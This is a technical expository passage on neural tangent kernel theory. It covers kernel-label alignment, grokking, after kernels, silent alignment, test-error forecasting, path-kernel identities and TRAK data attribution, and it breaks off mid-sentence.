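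Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, begin with a model that isn't a neural network at all. Each training input has a list of features, the lists form the columns of a matrix Ψ, and the kernel is K = ΨᵀΨ. Write Δ = f − y for the errors. With squared loss they shrink at the rate

dΔ/dt = −ηKΔ

Now let the features change too, in whatever direction makes the loss fall fastest at the next step, with a speed set by a number ρ. This gives

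dΨ/dt = ρη ΨΔΔᵀ

From these two equations, K changes at the rate ρη(KΔΔᵀ + ΔΔᵀK), and ΔΔᵀ changes at the rate −η(KΔΔᵀ + ΔΔᵀK). The sum K + ρΔΔᵀ therefore stays constant. If the outputs start at zero, then Δ starts at −y and ends at 0, so the final kernel is

K_final = K₀ + ρyyᵀ

The kernel grows only along the label pattern. In the example with 100 inputs, ρ = 0.05 produces exactly the rise from 1 to 6.

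Shan and Bordelon looked for a mechanism in gradient descent that would produce such features in a real network, and found one even in linear networks. When a linear network starts from small weights, each layer learns to pass on a single number, r · x, which is the component of the input x along one direction r. The first layer then contributes x · x′ to the kernel, and each of the L layers above it contributes a multiple of (r · x)(r · x′). Once the network fits the labels, r · x is proportional to the label, so these L terms add up to a multiple of L · yyᵀ. The kernel should therefore align more strongly with the labels in deeper networks, as it did in the ReLU networks that Shan and Bordelon trained on MNIST.

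In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the turn comes from the part of the kernel that belongs to the output weights, which is the inner product of the hidden activations on two inputs. Gradient descent raises the activation of a unit with a positive output weight on inputs labelled +1 and lowers it on inputs labelled −1. Units with negative output weights do the reverse. Across the training set, every unit's activations pick up a component along the labels. An approximate calculation for n training inputs gives growth along y about n/2 times faster than the average over all directions, early in training. The part of the kernel that belongs to the input weights grows equally in every direction. (When the starting weights are very small, the turn can be nearly complete before the outputs have grown much, an effect called silent alignment.)

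Alignment also speeds up training, beyond the speedup from the kernel's growth. Shan and Bordelon trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to separate odd from even digits, and compared it with gradient descent under its frozen initial kernel. The network's training loss fell faster, even when they scaled the frozen kernel up to the size of the final one.

None of this guarantees better predictions on new inputs. In the calculation for the ReLU network, the kernel aligns with the labels even though they are random and contain nothing to generalize. The formula for the final kernel covers only pairs of training inputs, but forecasting the output for a new input x also requires k(x). Shan and Bordelon list this restriction as a limitation of their work.

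### Alignment in deep image classifiers

In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) measured the kernel on test images as well. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and computed the kernel on batches of 100 images. The network has ten outputs per image, so each kernel matrix had 1,000 rows. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the average and largest eigenvalues had both grown more than a hundredfold.

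The larger eigenvalues grew faster than the smaller ones. Baratin and colleagues tracked this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum. It equals the number of eigenvalues when they are all the same size and approaches 1 when one dominates. In VGG19 it fell to less than a tenth of its initial value early in training, whereas it falls only from 100 to about 95 in the example with 100 inputs. The top 40 of VGG19's 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the total. Alignment with the labels rose throughout, on both training and test images. With the learning rate cut from 0.01 to 0.003, the effective rank levelled off about three times higher.

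Baratin and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones but kept the test labels correct. While test accuracy was still improving, the kernel aligned much more strongly with the correct labels of the test images than with the partly random labels of the training images, so it was aligning with the real pattern faster than with the noise. Later, as the network began to memorize the wrong labels and test accuracy fell, the kernel's effective rank on the training images rose again. Measuring this rank requires no test data, so a rise might serve as a warning of overfitting.

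The kernel also adapts to common patterns before rare ones. In another experiment, the team mixed 10,000 MNIST digits with 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters. Alignment rose sooner and reached a higher level on the digits than on the characters. A kernel extracted partway through training would probably forecast the network's outputs better for the digits than for the characters.

The infinite-width theory assigns the same kernel to every output of a classifier. Shan and Bordelon found that after training on MNIST, each of the ten outputs had a different kernel, aligned more with that output's digit than with the other nine. They call this kernel specialization, and a forecast that uses one kernel for all the classes can't reproduce it.

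### How the learning rate decides the outcome

In the width theorems, the network grows while the training set stays the same size. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) studied a more realistic case in which the width, the input dimension and the number of examples all grow in proportion. They used a tanh network with 1,500 hidden units and 2,000 examples with 1,000 input dimensions. The labels depended mainly on one direction in the input, with some noise. The researchers trained the network in four ways from the same starting weights and compared the results with regression on its initial kernel.

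| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| Gradient descent in small batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Gradient descent in small batches | 22.0 | 0.238 | One separates from the rest |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many become very large |
| Regression with the initial kernel | – | 0.319 | – |

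With the large learning rate, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the direction that determines the labels. This matches the effect Ba and colleagues analysed for a single large step, but here it happened during ordinary training. Adam changed the whole distribution of eigenvalues and gave the lowest error. The learning rates of 22.0 and 0.092 aren't comparable because they were used with different optimizers.

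Unchanged eigenvalues are weak evidence that a kernel forecast is accurate. Wang and colleagues count the two runs with unchanged eigenvalues as lazy, but the trained networks' test errors are about 15% higher than the initial kernel's, so their outputs must have differed from the kernel's predictions. Eigenvectors can rotate while the eigenvalues stay the same, and training may also stop before it reaches the kernel regression solution.

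Wang and colleagues also proved that after any fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate, the change in the kernel vanishes as the three sizes grow together. Even a network with no more hidden units than training examples therefore starts out in a phase where the initial kernel is nearly right, as Vyas and colleagues observed in the first half-epoch. The guarantee for the whole of training is weaker. If the hidden layer is wide enough relative to the input dimension and the learning rate is below a limit, the overall distribution of eigenvalues stays the same. The proof doesn't rule out a few outliers, and a single outlier whose eigenvector aligns with the labels is enough to change the forecast.

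### Grokking as a late departure from the lazy regime

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new inputs until much later. Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first moves toward the solution given by regression with its initial kernel and only later learns features.

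They demonstrate this in a network with N hidden units and an output scale γ:

f(x) = (γ/N) Σⱼ [wⱼ · x + (ε/2)(wⱼ · x)²]

The target is ½(β · x)², which depends on the input x only along the direction β. The inputs have D Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1/D. For ε = 1, the initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D on linear functions and 2/D² on quadratic ones. With D = 100 these are 0.01 and 0.0002, so the network initially learns linear functions 50 times faster than quadratic ones.

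At first, the network is close to a linear function of its input. The target has the same value at x and −x, so no linear function is correlated with it. But a linear function of 100 coordinates can match up to 100 training labels by coincidence, and each match adds error on new inputs. Kumar and colleagues split the test error into its sources and found that the linear part caused the early rise. The error fell once the hidden weights lined up with β and the linear part averaged out.

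How long this takes depends on γ. Raising γ makes the network lazier and lengthens the delay. In the limit of large γ, the network never improves on the poor solution given by its initial kernel. When γ is small, training and test error fall together. Lowering ε weakens the initial kernel on quadratic functions, which also lengthens the delay. The final test error is lower, however, because the network has to learn better features to fit the data.

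Grokking also depends on the size of the training set. Regression with the initial kernel needs on the order of D²/2 examples to generalize, or 5,000 for D = 100, while a network that learns features can manage with far fewer. Grokking occurs between these two sizes. Below that range the network never generalizes, and above it the training error can't fall without the test error falling too.

Kumar and colleagues produced the same three outcomes by relabelling random inputs with eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. The network generalized at once when the labels were the top eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th. Before training, a forecaster can measure the output scale and how well the labels match the kernel. A large scale and a poor match are reasons to expect a late change, though Kumar and colleagues don't give a formula for when it will happen.

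The kernel can keep changing after the training error becomes low. Once the errors are small, the training examples change the weights only slightly at each step, so an important change can take thousands of steps. Weight decay continues to change the weights even after the errors are gone. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up.

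Earlier explanations held that grokking happens mainly because weight decay shrinks the weights overall. But Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked modular addition while its weights grew. They argue that large starting weights matter because they make a network lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. *Position* (2025) takes the practical view that grokking results from a poor starting point, and that smaller initial weights or larger targets remove the delay.

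#### The dispute over transformers

Kumar and colleagues also changed the output scale of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, and the delay nearly disappeared at γ = 0.15. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that laziness isn't the reason. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by γ² to keep training speeds comparable. This is correct for squared loss and plain gradient descent, where the gradient grows roughly as γ². But the transformer uses cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so γ largely cancels and the learning rate needs no adjustment.

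At γ = 0.15 the rule multiplies the learning rate by about 44. Common implementations of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so weight decay also shrinks the weights about 44 times as much at each step. Singh and colleagues showed that raising either the learning rate or weight decay alone makes this transformer generalize sooner. When they held the learning rate fixed and varied only γ, the trend reversed, and larger output scales led to faster generalization.

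This is a strong objection to the transformer experiment, but it does not apply to the polynomial example, because that example uses squared loss and plain gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues had acknowledged that grokking under adaptive optimizers remained poorly understood.

Singh and colleagues go further, suggesting that the transformer learns features throughout training, with no lazy phase. Their evidence is that the effective rank of the activations just before the output, measured on training examples, changes continuously from the start. The tangent kernel depends on those activations, so it probably changes early too. How much that affects the outputs is harder to say. A direct test would linearize the transformer at its starting weights, train both versions, and check when their outputs start to differ. Singh and colleagues tracked only the activations, in one-layer transformers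 and, as a check, in three-layer ones.

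## Does the kernel taken after training reproduce the network?

Training aligns the kernel with the labels, so the kernel computed after training, called the after kernel, might describe the finished network. Classifiers built on it usually match the network's accuracy on small image tasks, and under special conditions they also match its individual outputs. But computing the after kernel requires the trained weights, so a match can only explain a network that has already been trained. When researchers used an after kernel to forecast how a network would do with more data, the kernel did worse than the network.

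### Refitting the after kernel

In 2021 Long tested after kernels on three two-class problems: telling 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. He used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one with four hidden layers of 94 units, each with about 100,000 weights, and averaged every result over ten runs. At several points in training, up to 200 epochs, he extracted the kernel, set the network's outputs aside, and fitted a hard-margin classifier to the same training images. That classifier is a weighted sum of gradient entries, w · ∇f(x), with w chosen to

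minimize ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ (w · ∇f(xᵢ)) ≥ 1 for every training input

Kernel regression without the initial output solves almost the same problem, except that each of these products has to equal 1.

The kernel taken after training (the after kernel) gave a much lower test error than the initial kernel for the fully connected network on digits and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. The convolutional network's initial kernel was already good on digits, so training improved it little. For much of training, the kernel classifier was more accurate than the network that supplied the kernel, but the network later caught up.

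In another experiment, Long varied the learning rate and stopped each network once its training loss reached 0.01. Larger learning rates gave better kernels at the same loss. But on 3 versus 8, the kernel classifier had a lower test error than the network at the end of training, so the two aren't guaranteed to match even when the training loss is almost zero.

A short calculation shows why the final gradients can reproduce a network at all. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^q. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

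θ · ∇f(x) = q f(x)

The trained network's output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of its own gradient entries, with weights θ/q. A kernel classifier is more restricted, because its weights must be a combination of the training gradients, Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). Long cites a theorem by Lyu and Li that, under certain conditions, training to convergence leads to the combination that the hard-margin classifier picks. This fits his observation that the network catches up late in training.

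In 2022, Vyas and colleagues compared the network with its after-training kernel on their dogs-and-horses task, over a wide range of training set sizes. At each size they trained the network, computed its kernel, and fitted that kernel to the same images. The kernel's error was very close to the network's. It was also close when they fitted the kernel to an equally large set of fresh images, so the match doesn't depend on using the same images twice.

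Both tests left out the trained network's outputs, so the refitted kernels lacked the advantage that Fort and colleagues' linearized models gained by starting from later checkpoints.

Still, both tests compared only error rates, which are easy to match. Vyas and colleagues also built a model from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion at the trained weights, without the tangent kernel, and its accuracy was very close to the network's too. In the bias-free ReLU network, differentiating twice gives θᵀ∇²f(x)θ = q(q − 1) f(x), so the second derivatives also contain enough information to reproduce the output. Good accuracy from the after kernel therefore shows that the trained weights contain useful features, but not that the network's outputs came from regression with that kernel.

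### A kernel that turns before the loss falls

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found conditions under which a trained network's outputs match kernel regression with its final kernel. The kernel must reach its final form, apart from scale, while it is still small and before the outputs have changed noticeably. After that, it can only grow by an overall factor. They call this silent alignment because the training loss barely changes while the kernel is taking its final form.

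A linear network with one hidden layer shows the mechanism:

f(x) = aᵀWx

W contains the input weights and a the output weights. The labels are sβ · x, where β is a direction of length 1 and s sets the strength of the signal. The inputs are whitened, which means that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. (With fewer examples than dimensions, β is the part of the target direction that the training inputs cover.) The tangent kernel is

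K(x, x′) = (Wx) · (Wx′) + |a|² (x · x′)

With squared loss averaged over the examples and a learning rate of 1, the weights move at the rates

da/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀa)

dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀ

All the weights start small, with a spread set by σ. The product Wᵀa is then far smaller than sβ, and early in training it can be ignored. What remains is

da/dt ≈ s Wβ and d(Wβ)/dt ≈ s a

Adding the two equations shows that a + Wβ grows as e^(st), and subtracting them shows that a − Wβ shrinks as e^(−st). The two vectors soon become nearly identical. For any direction v at right angles to β, Wv doesn't change at all, so the growing part of W soon dwarfs the rest and W is close to aβᵀ. Substituting this into the kernel gives

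K(x, x′) ≈ |a|² [ x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′) ]

The kernel is now twice as large along β as along any other direction. It keeps this shape, and only the factor |a|² changes, because the remaining error sβ − Wᵀa also points along β and W grows only in that direction. If we write c for |a|², which is also the coefficient the network has learned along β, the equations reduce to dc/dt = 2c(s − c), so c follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at s.

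The table follows a wide network with as many hidden units as input dimensions, for s = 1 and σ² = 0.0001.

| Time | Kernel along β, relative to other directions | Share of the target learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 52% |
| 7 | 2.00 | 98% |

At time 2 the kernel has almost finished turning, but the loss has fallen by only about half a per cent. Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay between the turn and the fall in loss, because the turn takes about 1/s for any σ, while the network learns little until c has grown from its starting value. Dividing σ² by 100 delays learning by another 2.3 units of time.

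The second half of the argument applies to any network whose kernel behaves this way. Once the kernel has the form g(t)K∞, where K∞ is the after kernel and g(t) a growing number, the training errors Δ obey

dΔ/dt = −g(t) K∞ Δ

If we measure time on a clock that runs at speed g(t), the equation becomes the one for a fixed kernel K∞. Integrating it gives the usual regression formula with the after kernel in place of the initial one. The period before the turn adds an error of at most about the kernel's size times the length of that period. Atanasov and colleagues prove that this error goes to zero as the starting weights shrink.

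The linear network's initial kernel leads to the same final function, though, so testing whether the after kernel is the better description requires a nonlinear network. Every linear function that fits the training data has coefficients sβ plus a component perpendicular to β. Regression with either kernel penalizes that component in the same way and sets it to zero.

### Whitened and ordinary images

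For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Atanasov and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel began to move only around time 300. They compared predictions on individual test images, which is stricter than comparing error rates. Regression with the kernel taken after training matched the network's outputs well, unlike regression with the initial kernel.

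Atanasov and colleagues found the same on whitened CIFAR-10 images, including for deeper ReLU networks trained on 3,000 examples. The outputs of a wide residual network trained on 100 whitened images also correlated strongly with the after kernel's. That experiment used Adam, which gives each parameter its own learning rate, so the kernel that governs training weights each gradient entry by that rate. They used the ordinary kernel because their software didn't support the weighted one.

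Whitening is a strong requirement, since ordinary photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the early equation for W contains Σβ instead of β, so the kernel first turns towards Σβ. Suppose the target depends equally on two directions, and the inputs have variance 9 along one and 1 along the other. Σβ then points about 39 degrees away from β. The linear network must end up aligned with β, so its kernel has to turn again. This second turn happens while the loss is falling, so the outputs accumulate under a kernel that is still changing shape.

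To measure the effect, Atanasov and colleagues raised the spread of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images along each direction to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means full whitening and 1 leaves the images unchanged. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on each version. The more whitened the images were, the better the after kernel predicted the network's outputs. On unwhitened images, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell, and the network's outputs differed from the after kernel's predictions. The after kernel still predicted those outputs substantially better than the initial kernel did.

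Small starting weights are the other requirement. Atanasov and colleagues show that in a network with q layers, the gradients initially change faster than the loss by a factor that grows as σ^(−q). This is the opposite of the lazy regime and corresponds to a very large laziness criterion κ. At intermediate starting weights the after kernel can be inaccurate, as in the four-weight example, where it gave 0.288 and the network gave 0.171. However, small starting weights in the first layer of the residual network made learning less stable and the alignment worse, so Atanasov and colleagues had to make them 20 times larger than those in the other layers.

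The theoretical guarantee is weaker for deeper networks and for more classes. With three or more layers, the time the kernel takes to turn and the time the network takes to learn grow at the same rate as the initial size of the weights, σ, shrinks, so smaller weights no longer separate them. In the experiments the kernel still turned first. With several outputs, the network learns one pattern of classes after another, strongest first, and the kernel must turn towards the weakest before the network learns the strongest. In a two-layer network, this requires the ratio of the strongest signal to the weakest to be much smaller than log(strongest signal/σ²). If the quotient inside the logarithm is 10,000, the logarithm is 9.2, so the strongest signal can be no more than a few times the weakest. On whitened MNIST with all ten digits, the kernel clearly turned before the network learned in the two-layer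 case, but less clearly in deeper networks.

### After kernels and growing training sets

An after kernel from a small training set could forecast the outputs of a network trained on a larger one if the kernel stopped improving beyond some number of examples.

Vyas and colleagues tested this idea and found that it didn't hold. They took kernels from networks after training them on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, then refitted each kernel to only 500 images. The kernels' error kept falling as the networks' training set grew throughout this range. Every kernel was refitted to the same 500 labels, so the improvement came from what the networks had learned during training.

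They also held the kernel fixed and increased the amount of data used to refit it.

| Model | Scaling exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 65% |
| After kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 79% |
| After kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 80% |

The percentages ignore the error floor in the fitted curves. The after kernels have lower exponents than the initial kernel even though they are far more accurate. A kernel taken after training on 16,000 labelled images is already accurate when refitted to a few hundred, so adding the rest improves it less. The kernel from 64,000 images was likewise more accurate than the one from 16,000 despite its slightly lower exponent. A kernel with a low exponent can therefore be accurate, but it is still a poor guide to the network's progress.

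This matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. The network's error was 5.45% with 16,000 images and 4.12% with 64,000. A kernel that started at 5.45% and improved with an exponent of 0.103 would reach about 4.7% at 64,000, fairly close to the network's error. Over a hundredfold increase in images, the kernel's exponent would leave about 62% of the initial error and the network's about 24%, so the forecast would be badly wrong.

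### Forecasting test error from a finite network's kernel

Forecasting how well kernel regression itself will do is easier. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) did this for the kernels of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. The paper computed each kernel either at random starting weights or at weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a new random output layer. It never computed a kernel after training on the target task, so these are not after kernels as defined so far.

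Their forecast uses generalized cross-validation, a formula from 1978 that needs no test data. Let λ be the strength of the regularization term, and μᵢ the eigenvalues of the table of kernel values divided by n. The predicted squared error on new inputs is

training error / [ (1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + μᵢ) ]²

Each term λ/(λ + μᵢ) is the fraction of a label pattern that the regression leaves unfitted. If the average fraction is small, the regression could have fitted almost any labels, so a low training error is weak evidence of a low test error. Suppose half the eigenvalues are 1, half are 0.01, and λ is 0.01. The average is about 0.255, so the formula multiplies the training error by about 15, and a training error of 0.01 gives a forecast of about 0.15.

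Over 90% of the forecasts were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between forecast and true error was at least 0.979 in each of five pairs of dataset and network. The forecast scaling exponents were within 0.03 of the measured ones. A standard alternative based on the norm of the fitted function correlated negatively with the true error in all five pairs, because the norm grew with the training set while the error fell.

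Wei and colleagues also used their theory to explain why pretraining helps. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the exponent for squared error was 0.059 with the kernel of a randomly initialized network and 0.162 with that of a pretrained one. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, it rose from 0.014 to 0.124. The pretrained kernels' eigenvalues fell off more slowly, which on its own would make learning harder, but their better alignment with the labels outweighed this. Baratin and colleagues had seen the kernel's eigenvalues become more concentrated during training, but they measured the kernel on the task the network was learning, whereas Wei and colleagues used a task it had not yet seen.

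Applying the formula to an after kernel and its own training set would be a mistake, because the theory assumes that the kernel was chosen without using the labels. The earlier example of a kernel turning towards its labels shows why. Suppose 100 inputs have random labels of +1 or −1, and the kernel starts as the identity. As λ approaches zero, the formula predicts a squared error of 1, which is correct, since this kernel predicts zero for every new input. If training then raises the eigenvalue along the label pattern from 1 to 6, the predicted error falls to about 0.03, but the true error still can't be below 1 on average because the labels are random. Refitting the kernel to fresh examples, as Vyas and colleagues did in one of their tests, would avoid this problem.

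Even a valid forecast of this type describes the kernel regression, not the network. In Wei and colleagues' main demonstration, the best regression for CIFAR-100 had a classification error of 19.9%, while fine-tuning the whole network from the same pretrained weights reached 15.9%. The formula does not predict that difference.

### What cheaper kernels lose

The full tangent kernel takes a lot of computation because each input has one gradient entry per weight. The most common shortcut keeps only the entries for the output weights, which are the activations of the last hidden layer. In Long's fully connected network, this reduces the gradient entries per image from about 100,000 to 94.

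Long compared the two kernels by their alignment, which is high when their tables of values are nearly proportional. At random initialization, the kernels were similar in all his networks. During training, they stayed similar for the convolutional network on digits but became less similar for the fully connected network on digits and the convolutional network on cats and dogs. The shortcut was therefore least faithful in the two cases where training had improved the kernel most.

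Accuracy followed a different pattern from kernel alignment. In most cases, classifiers built on the last layer were nearly as accurate as those built on the whole after kernel. This was also true on cats and dogs by the end of training. The clear exception was the convolutional network on 5 versus 6, where the last-layer classifier was less accurate even though the two kernels were similar. Two kernels can therefore be highly aligned and still produce classifiers that differ in accuracy.

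The losses are larger at pretrained weights. Wei and colleagues compared test errors on four image datasets, including one of flowers and one of food.

| Dataset and network | Last layer only | Tangent kernel | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

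Dropping the other layers reduces performance by 3 to 15 percentage points. Long's results probably differ because his last layers had been trained on the task itself, while these had been trained to recognize ImageNet classes. When the task changes, features from earlier layers become more useful, and only the full kernel includes them.

A second shortcut, used by Wei and colleagues, is to compute the kernel for a single output and use it for every class. A classifier with C classes has C outputs, so its full table of kernel values for n images has nC rows. For CIFAR-100 with 50,000 images, that is 5 million rows and 25 trillion entries, and the shortcut cuts the number of entries by a factor of 10,000. It is justified when the output layer is random, because the kernels of different outputs are then equal on average and the kernel between two different outputs averages zero. Training on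 the task removes this justification because it produces the kernel specialization that Shan and Bordelon observed.

### Kernels taken at a pretrained checkpoint

A kernel taken at pretrained weights doesn't depend on the labels of the next task, so it can be used to forecast fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks with a model pretrained to fill in missing words. The kernel performed well only when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, for instance by adding "It was" to a film review, to be completed with "great" or "terrible". When it performed well, it could often describe the course of fine-tuning too. Malladi and colleagues explain this by assuming that a very wide pretrained model already almost solves the prompted task, so the error signal is small and the weights hardly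 need to move. A new random output layer violates this assumption. For Adam, they replace one of the two gradients in the kernel with the signs of its entries, which is valid only early in training. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed diagonal linear networks, the family that includes the four-weight model. They found that fine-tuning can be lazy or rich, and in either case may or may not depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Which of these four regimes applies depends on the size of the original starting weights, their relative size in the two layers, and the size of the new output weights. A checkpoint kernel can forecast the result in the lazy regimes, but in the rich ones the kernel changes again during fine-tuning. In their model, the relative size of the layers affects fine-tuning but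 not the function learned in pretraining. Two pretrained networks with identical outputs can therefore differ in whether their kernels forecast fine-tuning, and a forecaster has to examine the weights to find out.

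## Can a network's output be traced to its training examples when the kernel moves?

A trained network's output on any input equals its initial output plus one contribution from each training example, however much the kernel changes. Calculating these contributions requires a record of the whole training run, so they can explain an output but can't forecast it. They also don't show what the output would have been without a particular example. Data attribution methods estimate this by predicting what networks retrained on part of the data would output, and the most accurate of these methods allow the kernel to change.

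### Adding up the whole of training

The equation for how an output moves, df(x)/dt = η Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)), is exact whether or not the kernel changes. Solving it in closed form required a constant kernel, but integrating both sides from the start of training to the end, at time T, does not:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ η ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) dt

Each term in the sum belongs to one training example. The term is large if the network still had a large error on that example at times when training on it strongly affected the output on x.

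Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rearranged this sum. A kernel machine predicts with Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, where training sets the constants aᵢ and b. Kernel regression is one example. To get this form, Domingos separated the kernel from the errors. The path kernel is

K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

and aᵢ is η times the average error on example i during training, with each moment weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). Their product is the original integral, so

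f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ)

Domingos proved this for any differentiable model and loss in the limit of small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that the integral only gains a factor if the learning rate varies over time.

Domingos concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, each represented by its gradient. He also argued that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. In his account, gradient descent only selects among features that a predefined function already supplies.

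### Coefficients that depend on the new input

The main objection is that aᵢ depends on x, because the average is weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). In an ordinary kernel machine, a training example has the same coefficient for every new input. Domingos acknowledged this difference in a remark after the proof and noted that b also depends on x. He argued that the coefficients still play a similar role, because an example gets more weight if the loss is more sensitive to it during training.

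The four-weight model shows how much the coefficients can vary. It has one training example, (2, 1) with label 1, and for α² = 0.05 its trained output on (1, −2) was 0.171. The kernel between the two inputs starts at 0, when the error is largest, and reaches 2.24 only as the error vanishes. The kernel between the training input and itself rises from 2 to 7.79. The average for the test input therefore gives more weight to late moments, when the error is small. After long training, the coefficient for the test input settles at about 60% of the one for the training input. Using the same coefficient for both would give an output of 0.288, which is the after kernel's incorrect prediction.

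If the coefficients aᵢ can depend on x, the sum Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) can equal any function F, using any kernel with positive values. Setting aᵢ = F(x) / (n K(x, xᵢ)) is enough. Anything we learn from the theorem must therefore come from its specific formula for the coefficients.

The theorem is also not evidence against feature learning. The path kernel includes every change in the gradients during training, so the identity holds equally well for a network that has learned which of 100 coordinates determines the label.

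Domingos also gives a version that keeps the errors inside the integral, so that every training example has the same constant coefficient. But a kernel has to be symmetric, and this integral contains the error on xᵢ but not on x, so swapping the two inputs changes its value. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to a similar formula by Chen and colleagues.

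### An exact version for finite steps

Bell and colleagues also dropped the assumption that training steps are small. In each step, the weights move in a straight line, in a direction set by the training gradients at the start. The output's gradient on a new input changes along that line, so its starting value doesn't give the exact change in output. For example, if the output is w² and a step moves w from 1 to 2, the gradient starts at 2, but the output rises by 3. The average gradient along the line is 3, which gives the correct change.

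Their formula therefore evaluates the training gradients at the start of each step and averages the new input's gradient along the line. The network's output is exactly the sum of these kernel machines, one per step. Within each step, the coefficients don't depend on the new input.

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, Bell and colleagues get a single kernel machine with constant coefficients by treating the log-probability of each class as the network's output. The loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope with respect to that output is always −1. The errors are now part of the gradients, which shrink as the network becomes more certain of the correct class.

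This answers the formal objection for such classifiers under two conditions. The initial output must be the same for every input, which the team ensured by starting the last layer at zero. The definition must also treat a training image and an identical test image as different points, because otherwise the kernel would not be symmetric. The kernel still depends on the labels, because they determine the path the weights take.

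In 2023 the team tested the formula on a small network that sorted points into three clusters, and it reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST. When they computed the new input's gradient once per step, as in the earlier discrete versions of Domingos's formula, the predictions differed visibly from the network's. Averaging the gradient over 200 points per step gave an accurate match. Domingos had expected the small-step approximation to be good in practice, but it was inaccurate for this network.

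### What the identity can forecast

For a network trained for 1,000 steps, reconstructing the output on one new input requires 200,000 gradients when averaging over 200 points per step. It also requires the weights at every step, including the final weights, and running the network once with those gives the same output. The identity can therefore only fit the output after training.

Another limitation is that an example's contribution doesn't equal the effect of removing it. In the fixed-kernel calculation with a single training example, training raised the output on x from −0.1 to 0.3. If the training set contains two copies of that example, each contributes 0.2, half of the rise. But if we remove one copy and retrain, the output still reaches 0.3, because training continues until the error on the remaining copy is gone.

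### Freezing the kernel to predict retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how a network's output would change if some training examples were removed. One approach, called datamodels, takes a lot of compute because it retrains the network on thousands of random subsets of the training data to fit a score for each example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates these scores from far fewer networks by freezing the kernel at the trained weights. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel.

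TRAK replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the trained weights. It uses log(p/(1 − p)) as the output, where p is the probability of the correct class. Under cross-entropy loss, training the expansion is then a logistic regression with gradients as inputs, and a formula from 1981 approximates how leaving out one example changes the result.

Because each gradient can have millions of entries, TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, φ(x). This roughly preserves inner products, and therefore the kernel. The score of training example i for the input x is

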